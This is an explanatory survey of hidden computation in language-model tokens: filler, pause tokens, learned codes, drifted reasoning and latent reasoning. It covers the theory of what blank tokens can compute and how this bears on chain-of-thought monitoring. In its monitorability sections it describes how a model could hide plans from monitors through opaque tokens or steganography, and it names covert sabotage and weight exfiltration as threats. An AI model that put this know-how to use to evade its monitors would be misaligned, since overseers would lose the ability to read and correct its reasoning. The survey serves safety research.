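# Hidden computation in emitted tokens: filler, pause and compressed reasoning tokens

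## How tokens carry computation, and how they can stop being readable

A large language model writes text in small units called tokens, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before answering a hard question, a model usually emits a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning between the question and the final answer. The CoT does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, even though it reads as if it does. A model can do useful computation while it emits a row of dots, a string of symbols that gained their meaning only through training, or prose that no longer means what an English reader takes it to mean. This is called hidden computation in emitted tokens, because readers can see the tokens but cannot tell from them what the model is computing.

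Hidden computation matters in practice because AI companies read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, lists monitoring of full transcripts, including chains of thought, among the company's internal safeguards. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From one token to the next

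Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. The network turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors up through the layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on the hidden states at earlier positions, and another operation then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities (this is called sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

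*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a test network with 28 layers, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. One token from this vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, so most of what the network computes at a position never reaches the text.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write the generation loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the network and $\oplus$ means "append". They compare it to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word to the board between resets. Such a person would write down results and leave out the steps behind them, and might well use abbreviations that nobody else could follow. The software also keeps vectors from earlier positions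 in the KV cache to save time, but the network could rebuild all of them from the text.

Attention at one layer reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can return from a high layer to a low one only through the sampled token, which is chosen from the top layer's output and fed into the bottom layer at the next position.

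### The same sum in numbers and in dots

A small puzzle in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows what a token can supply. The task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 00 when each column is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three numbers do, because the first column gives 1+7+2 = 10 and the second gives 0+3+7 = 10.

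A model that reasons in writing can list the sums of all six pairs (11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90) and check whether any of the four numbers completes one of them. Here, 10 completes 90. Once written, each sum enters the next forward pass at the first layer, as the question does, so every layer can work on it.

Six dots can replace the six written sums. The dots would be the same for any four numbers, so they carry no information about the numbers, but the network still computes a hidden state at every layer for each dot. Pfau and colleagues describe a possible mechanism. At each dot, one layer attends to two of the numbers and adds them, so each sum exists only as a vector in the hidden state. The next layer checks whether a third number completes the sum. The answer position then attends to all the dots and picks out a match if there is one.

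A written sum thus supplies both content and a place to compute, while a dot supplies only the place. When the network computes a sum at a dot, only higher layers can use it, at that position and later ones. This limit doesn't matter for the puzzle, because no pair sum depends on another and the network can compute them side by side at the dots, using what is called parallel width. Other tasks need serial depth, because each step depends on the result of the last and no shortcut exists. Extra dots don't help with these tasks once the layers run out, and the network has to write something down to go further. Theorems from complexity theory make this distinction exact.

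Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between cycles. Filler dots are consistent with this, because the question and the number of dots together determine every hidden state at the dots. The dots give the model more room to compute but add no information.

### Where uninformative tokens come from

A reader may be unable to recover a model's computation from its text for several different reasons. For comparison, the last row of the table describes a design that reasons without sampling tokens.

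| Case | What a reader sees | How it arises | Does it carry results back to the first layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | Dots, counting, repeated text | An experimenter inserts it | No |
| Pause tokens | One special symbol, repeated | Training adapts the network to use the extra positions | No |
| Shortened reasoning | Terse ordinary words | A prompt or training favours brevity | Yes, but fewer results |
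| Learned code | Symbols with no human meaning | Training sets the meaning of new "abstract tokens" | Yes |
| Drifted reasoning | Odd or garbled prose | A side effect of reinforcement learning | Yes, where the text still does work |
| Latent reasoning | Nothing | A hidden vector replaces the sampled token | Yes, as a vector |

Fixed filler tests whether a network can use extra token positions that it was not trained to use. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler after the question made the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 more accurate without such training, a gain called filler uplift. Filler before the question gave no gain on the same tasks. This fits the mechanism, because a position can attend only to what comes before it, so computation at a dot before the question cannot draw on the question.

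Pause tokens go back to Goyal and colleagues (2024), who, according to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), gave models explicit extra tokens as "thinking time". *Thinking Without Words* trains models to reason in a learned code made of abstract tokens. Both kinds of token look equally opaque, but only the abstract tokens can return results to the first layer. A repeated pause symbol is always the same, so it carries no result, while each abstract token is chosen from a set of different ones, and that choice can carry a result. A learned code can therefore extend serial depth much as English does, even though readers don't know what its tokens mean.

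Shortened reasoning uses words with their usual meanings but leaves out some steps. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second. The model must compute each omitted step within a forward pass, so its number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can omit.

Latent reasoning removes that limit by feeding the network's final hidden state directly back in as the next input, so the computation can run for many steps without producing text. Tokens in a private code, by contrast, leave a record that someone might decode.

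### How training on answers shapes the text

Drifted text can arise, without anyone designing it, from reinforcement learning (RL) on final answers, the kind of training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program checks only the final answer and rewards the attempt if it is right. An update to the network's weights then makes all the tokens in rewarded attempts more probable, including the reasoning, and those in failed attempts less probable. So broken grammar that happened to precede right answers would be reinforced as much as clear prose.

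*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, compares reasoning text under this kind of training to the network's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. Since the text isn't penalised for revealing an intention to cheat, a monitor may well be able to find one there. Training doesn't reward readability either, so the text stays in recognisable English because the network learned to predict human writing during pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "natural language prior" and judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but they warn that much more RL could change that.

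Developers can also put pressure on the text directly, for instance by penalizing length or rewarding a certain style. The pressure may also be accidental. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding final answers that look good to human raters may affect the reasoning too, because largely the same weights produce both.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Writers on this subject use three terms that are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a human or machine reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is how closely the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour from its reasoning and outputs.

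Text can be easy to follow and still mislead. Levy and colleagues give the example of a process that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, but adds ten to each number before writing it and subtracts ten before using it. It therefore writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. These are plain numbers and the computation depends on each of them, but a reader who takes them at face value will get every one wrong.

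A chain of thought can also contain all the reasoning needed for the answer but be unreadable to the user. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a scale from 0 to 4 for legibility to an unaided human who reads the language of the prompt, and a separate scale for coverage, meaning whether all the needed reasoning is present. A chain of thought in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and full marks for coverage, though an automated monitor that can process the language might still be able to follow all of it.

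Faithfulness and monitorability come apart in an experiment by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had a model, DeepSeek-14B, examine code for security flaws, and then suppressed a direction in its hidden states that tracks the written step "identify a vulnerability". The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions. That is some evidence that the written step has to do with the answer, though thin (p = 0.051). Next they gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer, and asked it to grade the analysis. The jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. It unanimously passed one analysis that blamed a buffer overflow on null characters inside a string, which cannot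 happen, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The reasoning was there to read and the monitor misjudged it. (Grading a security analysis is harder than spotting a sentence like "let's hack", so the result says little about monitors for open misconduct.)

In a companion study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success does not show that the reasoning text helped. Seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind these changes in answer.

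Developers have not agreed on how to measure legibility. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on it but define it differently.

### Why long reasoning should have to show

The safety argument comes from Korbak and colleagues. A forward pass has limited depth, so a model can think only so far in a single step, as the journalist Hashim (2026) puts it in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Elaborate misconduct, such as covert sabotage or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, takes long planning in which each step builds on the last, so the planning has to pass through the text at some point. People can read that text because the model learned language from people.

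Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its propensity to do so. Models often write out their intentions when they don't need to, which helps monitors, but a model with a reason to hide its intentions could stop. Only the need would force such a model to keep writing out its reasoning, and the claim that this need exists depends on several premises.

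1. *The sampled token is the only way back to the first layer.* Latent reasoning breaks this premise outright. It may already be under strain: Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that loops through layers repeatedly. OpenAI researchers, among them chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, objected that the company had limited its extent.

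2. *Dangerous planning is too long for one forward pass.* Korbak and colleagues themselves leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. How much fits in a pass is an empirical matter, and the amount is growing. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the safety group attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Astra is a jump on the other side. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* guesses that, without writing any reasoning, Astra completes half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is soft, because it assumes that Astra would score zero on ten longer benchmarks that do not exist, and one commenter would say only "north of 8 minutes". Subramani, with a small set of hand-picked questions, found that Astra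 could chain roughly four or five facts without written reasoning where GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. Filler matters here too, since planning that splits into parallel pieces may need far less depth than its length suggests.

3. *The part that reaches the text is the part that gives the plan away.* A model might write down harmless intermediate results and keep their purpose in its hidden states. The more steps a shortened chain of thought leaves out, the more room there is for this.

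4. *The words keep their ordinary meaning.* Learned codes give this up by design, and drift under RL could wear it away. A model could also conceal a message inside innocent prose, which is called steganography. OpenAI reports no evidence of that in Astra, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

5. *The monitor understands what it reads.* The jury that accepted the impossible buffer overflow had the whole text in front of it.

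Astra's decline in monitorability is not by itself evidence against the first premise. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Korbak, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models rather than changes in architecture. If he is right, a model can become harder to monitor even though its long reasoning still has to pass through text.

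## What extra blank tokens can and cannot compute in theory

Complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve problems, can be used to state precisely, and partly prove, the claim that blank tokens add parallel width but not serial depth. The theory applies equally to a dot, a trained pause symbol or a line of lorem ipsum, as long as the content does not depend on anything the model has worked out.

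### Circuits and two classes of problem

The theorems compare transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates joined by wires. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit, and the last gate gives a yes-or-no answer. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits are a suitable model for transformers because a transformer also computes in a fixed number of parallel stages.

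One circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. Complexity classes differ in how fast the circuits' size and depth may grow with $n$.

Circuits in the class AC0 use NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Their depth stays the same for every $n$, and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$ (a "polynomial" size). For example, an AC0 circuit can check whether a string of bits contains two 1s in a row. A separate AND gate checks each neighbouring pair, and one OR gate combines the results. A 20-bit string takes 19 AND gates and one OR gate, and the depth is 2 however long the string gets. The puzzle about three numbers that add up to 00 is also in AC0. Whether three given numbers work depends on only six digits, so a small circuit of fixed size can check them. Twenty numbers need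 1,140 such checks, which can all run at once.

The class TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if more than a set number of their inputs are 1. This makes counting possible. The standard example is parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. For five bits, five threshold gates can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. If the string has three 1s, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Inverting every second output gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A final gate takes these values and outputs 1 if more than two of them are 1, which happens exactly when the count is odd. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0.

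Some problems seem to lie outside both classes. One is to work out where a ball ends up if it starts under one of five cups in a row and someone follows a list of $n$ instructions that each rearrange all five cups. This is a case of composing permutations, which Pfau and colleagues place outside TC0, along with deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Their placement rests on a widely held conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

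### The ceiling on blank tokens

Adding dots does not take a transformer beyond TC0 if its number of layers is fixed and the number of dots is polynomial in the input length. Pfau and colleagues give a short argument for this, based on earlier work showing that a threshold circuit can simulate any transformer reading $m$ tokens, with a depth that depends only on the number of layers and a size polynomial in $m$. For example, if the size is $m^3$ and we add $n^2$ dots to an input of $n$ tokens, then $m$ is about $n^2$ and the circuit has about $n^6$ gates. That is still polynomial in $n$, and the depth is unchanged because dots add no layers.

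A written chain of thought avoids this ceiling because the network runs again after each token, with that token as new input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that may write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The written tokens record what the machine did at each step, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the network does three things:

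1. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's current place on the tape.
2. It attends to the most recent step at which the machine was in that place.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Each step is easy for a few layers, and the written record lets the network do any number of them in sequence.

### Pause tokens as gates and wires

The TC0 upper bound does not determine how much of TC0 a transformer with blank tokens can compute. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, answer this by using pause tokens to simulate circuits. Their construction uses one token for each gate and one for each wire, and two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer.

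A circuit that checks four bits, such as 0, 1, 1, 0, for two 1s in a row has three AND gates with two wires each and one OR gate with three wires. With nine wires and four gates, it needs 13 pause tokens.

In the transformer's first layer, each wire token attends to the position where its wire starts and copies the value there. If the wire leads to an AND gate, the token also flips the value. The tokens for the middle AND gate's two input wires each copy a 1 and flip it to 0.

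In the next layer, each gate token attends to its own wires and averages their flipped values. An AND gate outputs 1 only if this average is zero, which means that every input was 1. The middle AND gate therefore outputs 1. Each of the other two has one input that is 0, so its average is one half and it outputs 0.

Two more layers handle the OR gate the same way, but without flipping. Its wires copy 0, 1 and 0, and the average is above zero, so the gate outputs 1. The circuit has depth 2, so the transformer needs four layers.

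The 13 tokens are identical, so their positional encodings must determine what each one computes. A positional encoding is a set of numbers that the network adds or attaches to a token's vector to mark its place. In the proof, these numbers contain the circuit's wiring diagram.

How large a class this construction covers depends on precision, the number of bits with which the network stores each number. An AND or OR gate needs to know only whether an average is zero, and a few bits are enough for that however long the input is. A threshold gate may have to tell 50 out of 100 from 51 out of 100, so its precision must grow with the number of inputs, though only as fast as $\log n$. London and Kanade prove two equalities for transformers with a fixed number of layers, hidden states whose length grows as $\log n$, and polynomially many pause tokens:

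- With constant precision, these transformers compute exactly AC0.
- With logarithmic precision, they compute exactly TC0.

London and Kanade also prove that, at constant precision, transformers need pause tokens to compute everything in AC0. Without them, a transformer's work is bounded by a fixed power of $n$, and whatever that power is, AC0 contains problems that need more gates. This proof allows a different network for each input length. When a simple program must generate all the networks (a condition called uniformity), they prove a weaker result. It compares transformers of the same fixed depth and allows $2^{(\log n)^c}$ pause tokens for some constant $c$, which is more than any polynomial. For $n$ = 1,024 and $c$ = 2, that is $2^{100}$ tokens.

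The paper proves no separation at logarithmic precision. Proving that pause tokens help there would require finding a problem in TC0 that provably needs a larger circuit than one equivalent to a transformer without them. The best known lower bounds for certain problems are only slightly above $n$ wires, while attention between all pairs of tokens already takes about $n^2$. Pause tokens may well add power at logarithmic precision, which suits most real models, but this is unproved.

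In this construction, more pause tokens allow more gates in each layer of the circuit, but a deeper circuit needs a deeper transformer. London and Kanade also prove that, at constant precision, a transformer with any given number of layers cannot solve some problems that a deeper one can, even with polynomially many pause tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use $T$ written tokens to solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, whatever the circuit's depth. For a circuit of 1,000 gates where each gate depends on the one before, it would need about 1,000 written tokens, while London and Kanade's construction would need 2,000 layers.

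### A token for every combination

Pfau and colleagues had earlier described the use of filler in terms of logic. Their puzzle is to decide whether there are numbers $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ that add up to 00. Written as a formula, this has three nested quantifiers, one "there is" for each number. They argued that a problem with $k$ nested quantifiers becomes solvable with $n^k$ filler tokens, because the tokens can list every combination of values. The argument depends on suitable positional encodings, and they could not show that filler makes every problem in TC0 solvable.

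Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, closed this gap for transformers with logarithmic precision. They assign each blank token one combination of values for the formula's variables. With $n$ = 20 positions, two variables need 20 × 20 = 400 tokens, and three need 8,000.

Suppose the question is whether any item in a list of 20 appears twice. The formula has two variables, $i$ and $j$, for the positions of the two items. Each blank token computes its values of $i$ and $j$ by dividing its own number by 20. With tokens and positions numbered from zero, token 47 stands for $i$ = 7 and $j$ = 2, because 47 = 2 × 20 + 7. It attends to positions 7 and 2 in the list to fetch the items, then stores whether they match. All 400 tokens do this at the same time, except those where $i$ and $j$ are equal, which skip the comparison.

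To check whether "there is a $j$" holds, each token attends to the 20 tokens that share its value of $i$ and averages their results. The average is at least 1/20 if any of them is a match and 0 if none is, so a cut-off of 1/40 separates the two cases. For "every $j$", the cut-off is 39/40. The network then does the same for $i$, after which every token holds the answer. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests and does not change with the length of the list.

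TC0 contains exactly the problems that such formulas can express when they can also use "for most pairs $i$ and $j$". The transformer evaluates this phrase by averaging over all pairs and comparing the result with one half. So polynomially many blank tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC0 and, by Pfau and colleagues' upper bound, no others.

The proof shows that $n^k$ tokens are enough, but a given problem may need far fewer. For 20 numbers, the proof's method would use 8,000 tokens to solve the three-number puzzle. Storing one pair sum at each dot takes only 190 tokens, because attention can search for the third number.

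*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives another reason padding is useful to theorists. TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, even $n^{100}$, but a given transformer without padding does an amount of work that grows as a fixed power of $n$, so it rarely matches a whole complexity class neatly. Padding lets the amount of work grow to fit the class.

### What looping adds

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. This adds depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal combine looping with padding and let the number of loops grow with the length of the input.

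The cup problem shows how this helps. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the network can combine instructions 1 and 2, instructions 3 and 4, and so on, all at once. With 1,024 instructions, the first round leaves 512 rearrangements, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. A block that does one round per loop therefore needs ten loops, or $\log_2 n$ loops for $n$ instructions.

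Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomial padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, which allows the same gates as TC$^0$ but lets the depth grow as $(\log n)^d$. Together, the classes TC$^d$ for all $d$ make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than PTIME, so padding and looping should remain weaker than a long written chain of thought.

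The table compares these resources for transformers with logarithmic precision. The rows on written tokens come from Kolaitis and Sengupta, who show that a very short chain of thought stays within TC0, so writing tokens is not enough by itself to go beyond that class.

| What the model gets besides its fixed layers | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Some or all of TC0 |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC0 |
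| Polynomially many blank tokens and about $\log n$ loops | Exactly TC1 |
| About $\log n$ written tokens | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About $n$ written tokens | All linear-time problems, and nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly PTIME |

A model that always loops the same number of times stays in the same class, because it is equivalent to a deeper network with a fixed number of layers, but looping may still help it a lot in practice. Looping also increases opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential computation that passes through no readable token. Researchers have started to combine looping with blank tokens in trained models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) places a fixed number of identical learned tokens between question and answer, in blocks that are each meant to hold one step of a chain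 of thought.

### Which assumptions matter

London and Kanade's transformers use softmax attention, as real models do, and their hidden state vectors grow with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers use one set of weights for all inputs and a simplified attention that spreads evenly over the best-matching positions. Such differences can change what a transformer can compute without padding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of them matter once a model has polynomially many blank tokens.

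They find that precision and depth affect what the model can compute, but the kind of attention does not. The length of the hidden states doesn't matter either, as long as each one has enough bits to tell every position apart, which takes 10 bits for 1,024 positions. Increasing precision beyond $\log n$ adds nothing. For the same total number of bits, a few numbers whose precision grows give TC0, while a growing list of low-precision numbers gives only AC0.

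London and Kanade note that 32-bit numbers are nearly always precise enough for realistic inputs, but that operators increasingly compress models to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Compressing only the weights leaves the model in TC0, provided it can still make exact comparisons. If the operator also compresses the hidden states to constant precision, the theory limits the model to AC0, so it cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

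Svete and colleagues warn that their results, especially the upper bounds, may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that real models mostly use, because the proofs depend on how fixed-point numbers round. The ceiling also depends on the architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that padded hybrid models, in which only some of the layers use attention, can solve everything in NC1, a class that includes the cup problem and is probably larger than TC0.

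Larger hidden states may also provide width. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers whose hidden states grow polynomially with input length can compute everything in AC0 or TC0 without padding. However, the proof allows an unrelated network for each input length. Svete and colleagues don't allow this, and they say it is still an open question how far larger hidden states can replace padding.

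### From the theorems to a real model

The theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, so they are only limited evidence about any particular model. The cup problem is probably outside TC0, in which case no fixed number of layers can solve it for every $n$. But combining a million instructions in pairs takes only 20 rounds. London and Kanade cite a proof that a depth of about $\log n$ is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input once. A network with several dozen layers could therefore, in principle, solve the cup problem for any list that fits in its context window, without writing anything.

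The number of layers limits a network more tightly on problems with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder each time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tested repeated squaring, permutations and circuit evaluation, and found that written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

Real models seem to stay far below what their depth would allow. In Subramani's test, GPT-6 Astra could chain only about four or five facts, and the theory doesn't explain why. This theoretical limit is a poor guide to how much a model can plan without writing out its reasoning.

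The positive results are just as imprecise about how many blank tokens are needed. "Polynomially many" can be a great many, since a formula with four variables over 20 positions would take 160,000 by Merrill and Sabharwal's method. Svete and colleagues point out that nobody knows the minimum for particular problems. They also conjecture that reasonable transformers without padding cannot solve every problem in AC0 or in TC0, which would mean that blank tokens add power at logarithmic precision. This is unproven, so they may add none there. It is also possible, though few expect it, that TC0 equals PTIME and blank tokens can do everything that written reasoning can.

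These results don't establish whether training would find the constructions. In London and Kanade's proof, the positional encodings contain the circuit for one problem. A general-purpose model uses the same positional encodings for all its tasks, so it would have to determine what each blank should compute from the question and the blank's position. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues and by London and Kanade, small models learned to use blanks only when the training data spelled out parallel steps.

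London and Kanade conclude that the risk of models using pause tokens for deceptive reasoning is limited. They argue that pause tokens help only with parallel problems, that reasoning data mostly shows sequential steps, and that a model trained to predict text will tend to write meaningful tokens. They add that Bharadwaj recovered hidden content from a model's intermediate layers.

This is a reasonable view of models that mainly imitate human text. It is less convincing for models trained with reinforcement learning on final answers, because this training doesn't require the solution to look like anything in the data. The point about parallel problems is reassuring only if harmful planning needs many steps in sequence, which Korbak and colleagues left open. Pfau and colleagues are more worried, and expect models to start using filler if enough problems in ordinary language are parallel and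 ordinary text teaches models how to split them up.

### Tokens that the model chooses

The limit on what blank tokens can compute holds because they can all be written down before the model starts. Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as a chain of thought in which the only permitted token is a blank. If the chain of thought can contain even a few different tokens, the model can exceed this limit.

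Suppose a model working on the cup problem can emit any of five punctuation marks, one for each place in the row. After each instruction, it emits the mark for the ball's new place. This requires looking up only the current instruction and the previous mark, which a few layers can do however long the list is. To a reader, the output would look as empty as a row of dots. Yet if the usual conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth could solve the problem for lists of every length by emitting only dots. Even with just two kinds of mark, each emitted mark carries one bit, which is enough to keep a running parity.

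Pfau and colleagues call a computation instance-adaptive when a later token depends on a result found at an earlier one, and they note that filler cannot support it. The choice of a filler token doesn't depend on any earlier result, even when the model samples the token itself. If a model counts to 100 or repeats the question, for example, the tokens can be predicted from the prompt, so they carry no results forward.

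The same upper bound applies to a model that emits dots and controls only when to stop, if the number of dots is polynomial in the input length. A circuit can compute in parallel, for every possible number of dots, whether the model would stop there and what it would answer, then output the answer from the earliest stop.

The theorems about written reasoning require only that the tokens carry results, so they also apply to learned codes and to prose whose meaning has drifted from ordinary usage. The limit on what blank tokens can compute is therefore no reason to feel reassured about an unreadable chain of thought that the model wrote itself.

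Such a chain has a weakness that blank tokens lack, because its results have to be in the text. Replacing the five punctuation marks with dots, or shuffling them, would make the model lose track of the ball. An investigator can use edits like these to test whether the model relies on a strange passage.

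## Training small models to use filler and pause tokens

A network that could use blank tokens may never learn to. The proofs describe weights that use every blank, but training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce prediction errors. If no small step towards using the blanks reduces those errors, the network will not learn to use them. Researchers have studied this mainly in models small enough to train many times under different conditions.

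### Pause tokens in ordinary language models

*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of training a model to pause. Earlier, Burtsev and colleagues (2020) had put extra tokens in front of the input while training on a task, with very little gain. Lanham and colleagues (2023) had replaced a trained model's chain of thought with dots and found no gain. Goyal and colleagues suspected that a model trained without extra tokens never learns to use them, so they added them during training.

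The pause token is a new vocabulary entry with its own learned vector, which increases the model's parameter count by about one part in a million. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't mark where an answer begins, so the researchers inserted pauses at random positions, where they made up about 10% of each training sequence.

Suppose a pause follows "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat". At "sat", the next token is the pause, and training ignores the model's prediction. At the pause, the next token is "on", and training scores the prediction as usual. This gives the model one more position for computation before it predicts "on". Goyal and colleagues did not score predictions of the pauses because pauses serve only to delay the next real token, and learning to produce them would be a distraction.

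Finetuning then trains the pretrained model on one task, with 10 or 50 pauses appended to each question and only the answer scored. When the model is in use, the software appends the same number of pauses and discards all output until the last pause, so the model does not decide when to pause or for how long.

They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. To find out at which stage the pauses matter, they tried all four combinations of pretraining and finetuning with and without pauses. The table gives the larger model's scores in percent, averaged over five finetuning runs. Where finetuning included pauses, it shows the better of the results with 10 and 50 pause tokens.

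| Task | No pauses | Pretraining only | Finetuning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
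| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both pretraining and finetuning, the model improved on every task except HellaSwag. With pauses only in finetuning, the gains were small, and scores on GSM8K and Web Questions fell. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining gives a model a strong bias towards quick computation, which a short finetuning stage cannot undo. Pauses in pretraining alone clearly helped on only two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the pauses present when the model answers, not from a general improvement during pretraining.

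The better number of pauses depended on the task. GSM8K accuracy was 8.5% with 10 pauses and 7.7% with 50, while SQuAD did better with 50. A model trained with pauses at both stages still beat the baseline when it got half as many pauses as in finetuning, but its performance dropped drastically when it got none. The model may have relied on what it computed at the pauses, or questions without pauses may just have become unfamiliar. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that inserting filler tokens also changes positions and attention patterns, so a gain need not come from extra computation alone.

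Pauses before the question also helped, but less, raising the SQuAD score to 44.0%, compared with 55.9% for pauses after it. A pause before the question could still attend to it because Goyal and colleagues let all positions in the prompt attend to each other during finetuning, not just to earlier positions.

The evidence depends heavily on SQuAD, where the 130M model showed no gain, though it improved on six other tasks. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between runs. The five runs differed only in finetuning, so they don't measure how much results would vary between ordinary pretraining runs. Pauses probably helped the larger model, but these benchmarks can't show what it computed during the pauses.

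### A puzzle that calls for dots

Pfau and colleagues chose tasks whose solutions they could specify exactly. Their main task, 3SUM, is to find three numbers that add up to zero in every column. In the filler version, dots replace the written pair sums.

The pairs come in the same order for every list of a given length, so with four numbers, the model can always add the third and fourth at the sixth dot.

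The model was a four-layer Llama with 34 million parameters, trained from random weights on 10 million examples. Half the examples contained the written pair sums and half contained dots. The test used only dots. A comparison model was trained to answer immediately, using examples with nothing between question and answer, and made five times as many passes through the data.

With six three-digit numbers, both models learned the task. As the lists grew longer, the model without dots fell behind, and with twelve numbers it reached only 66% accuracy, which Pfau and colleagues describe as close to random. The model with dots stayed at 100%. Making the numbers longer had a similar effect. With eight numbers in the list, a gap between the models appeared once each number had six digits.

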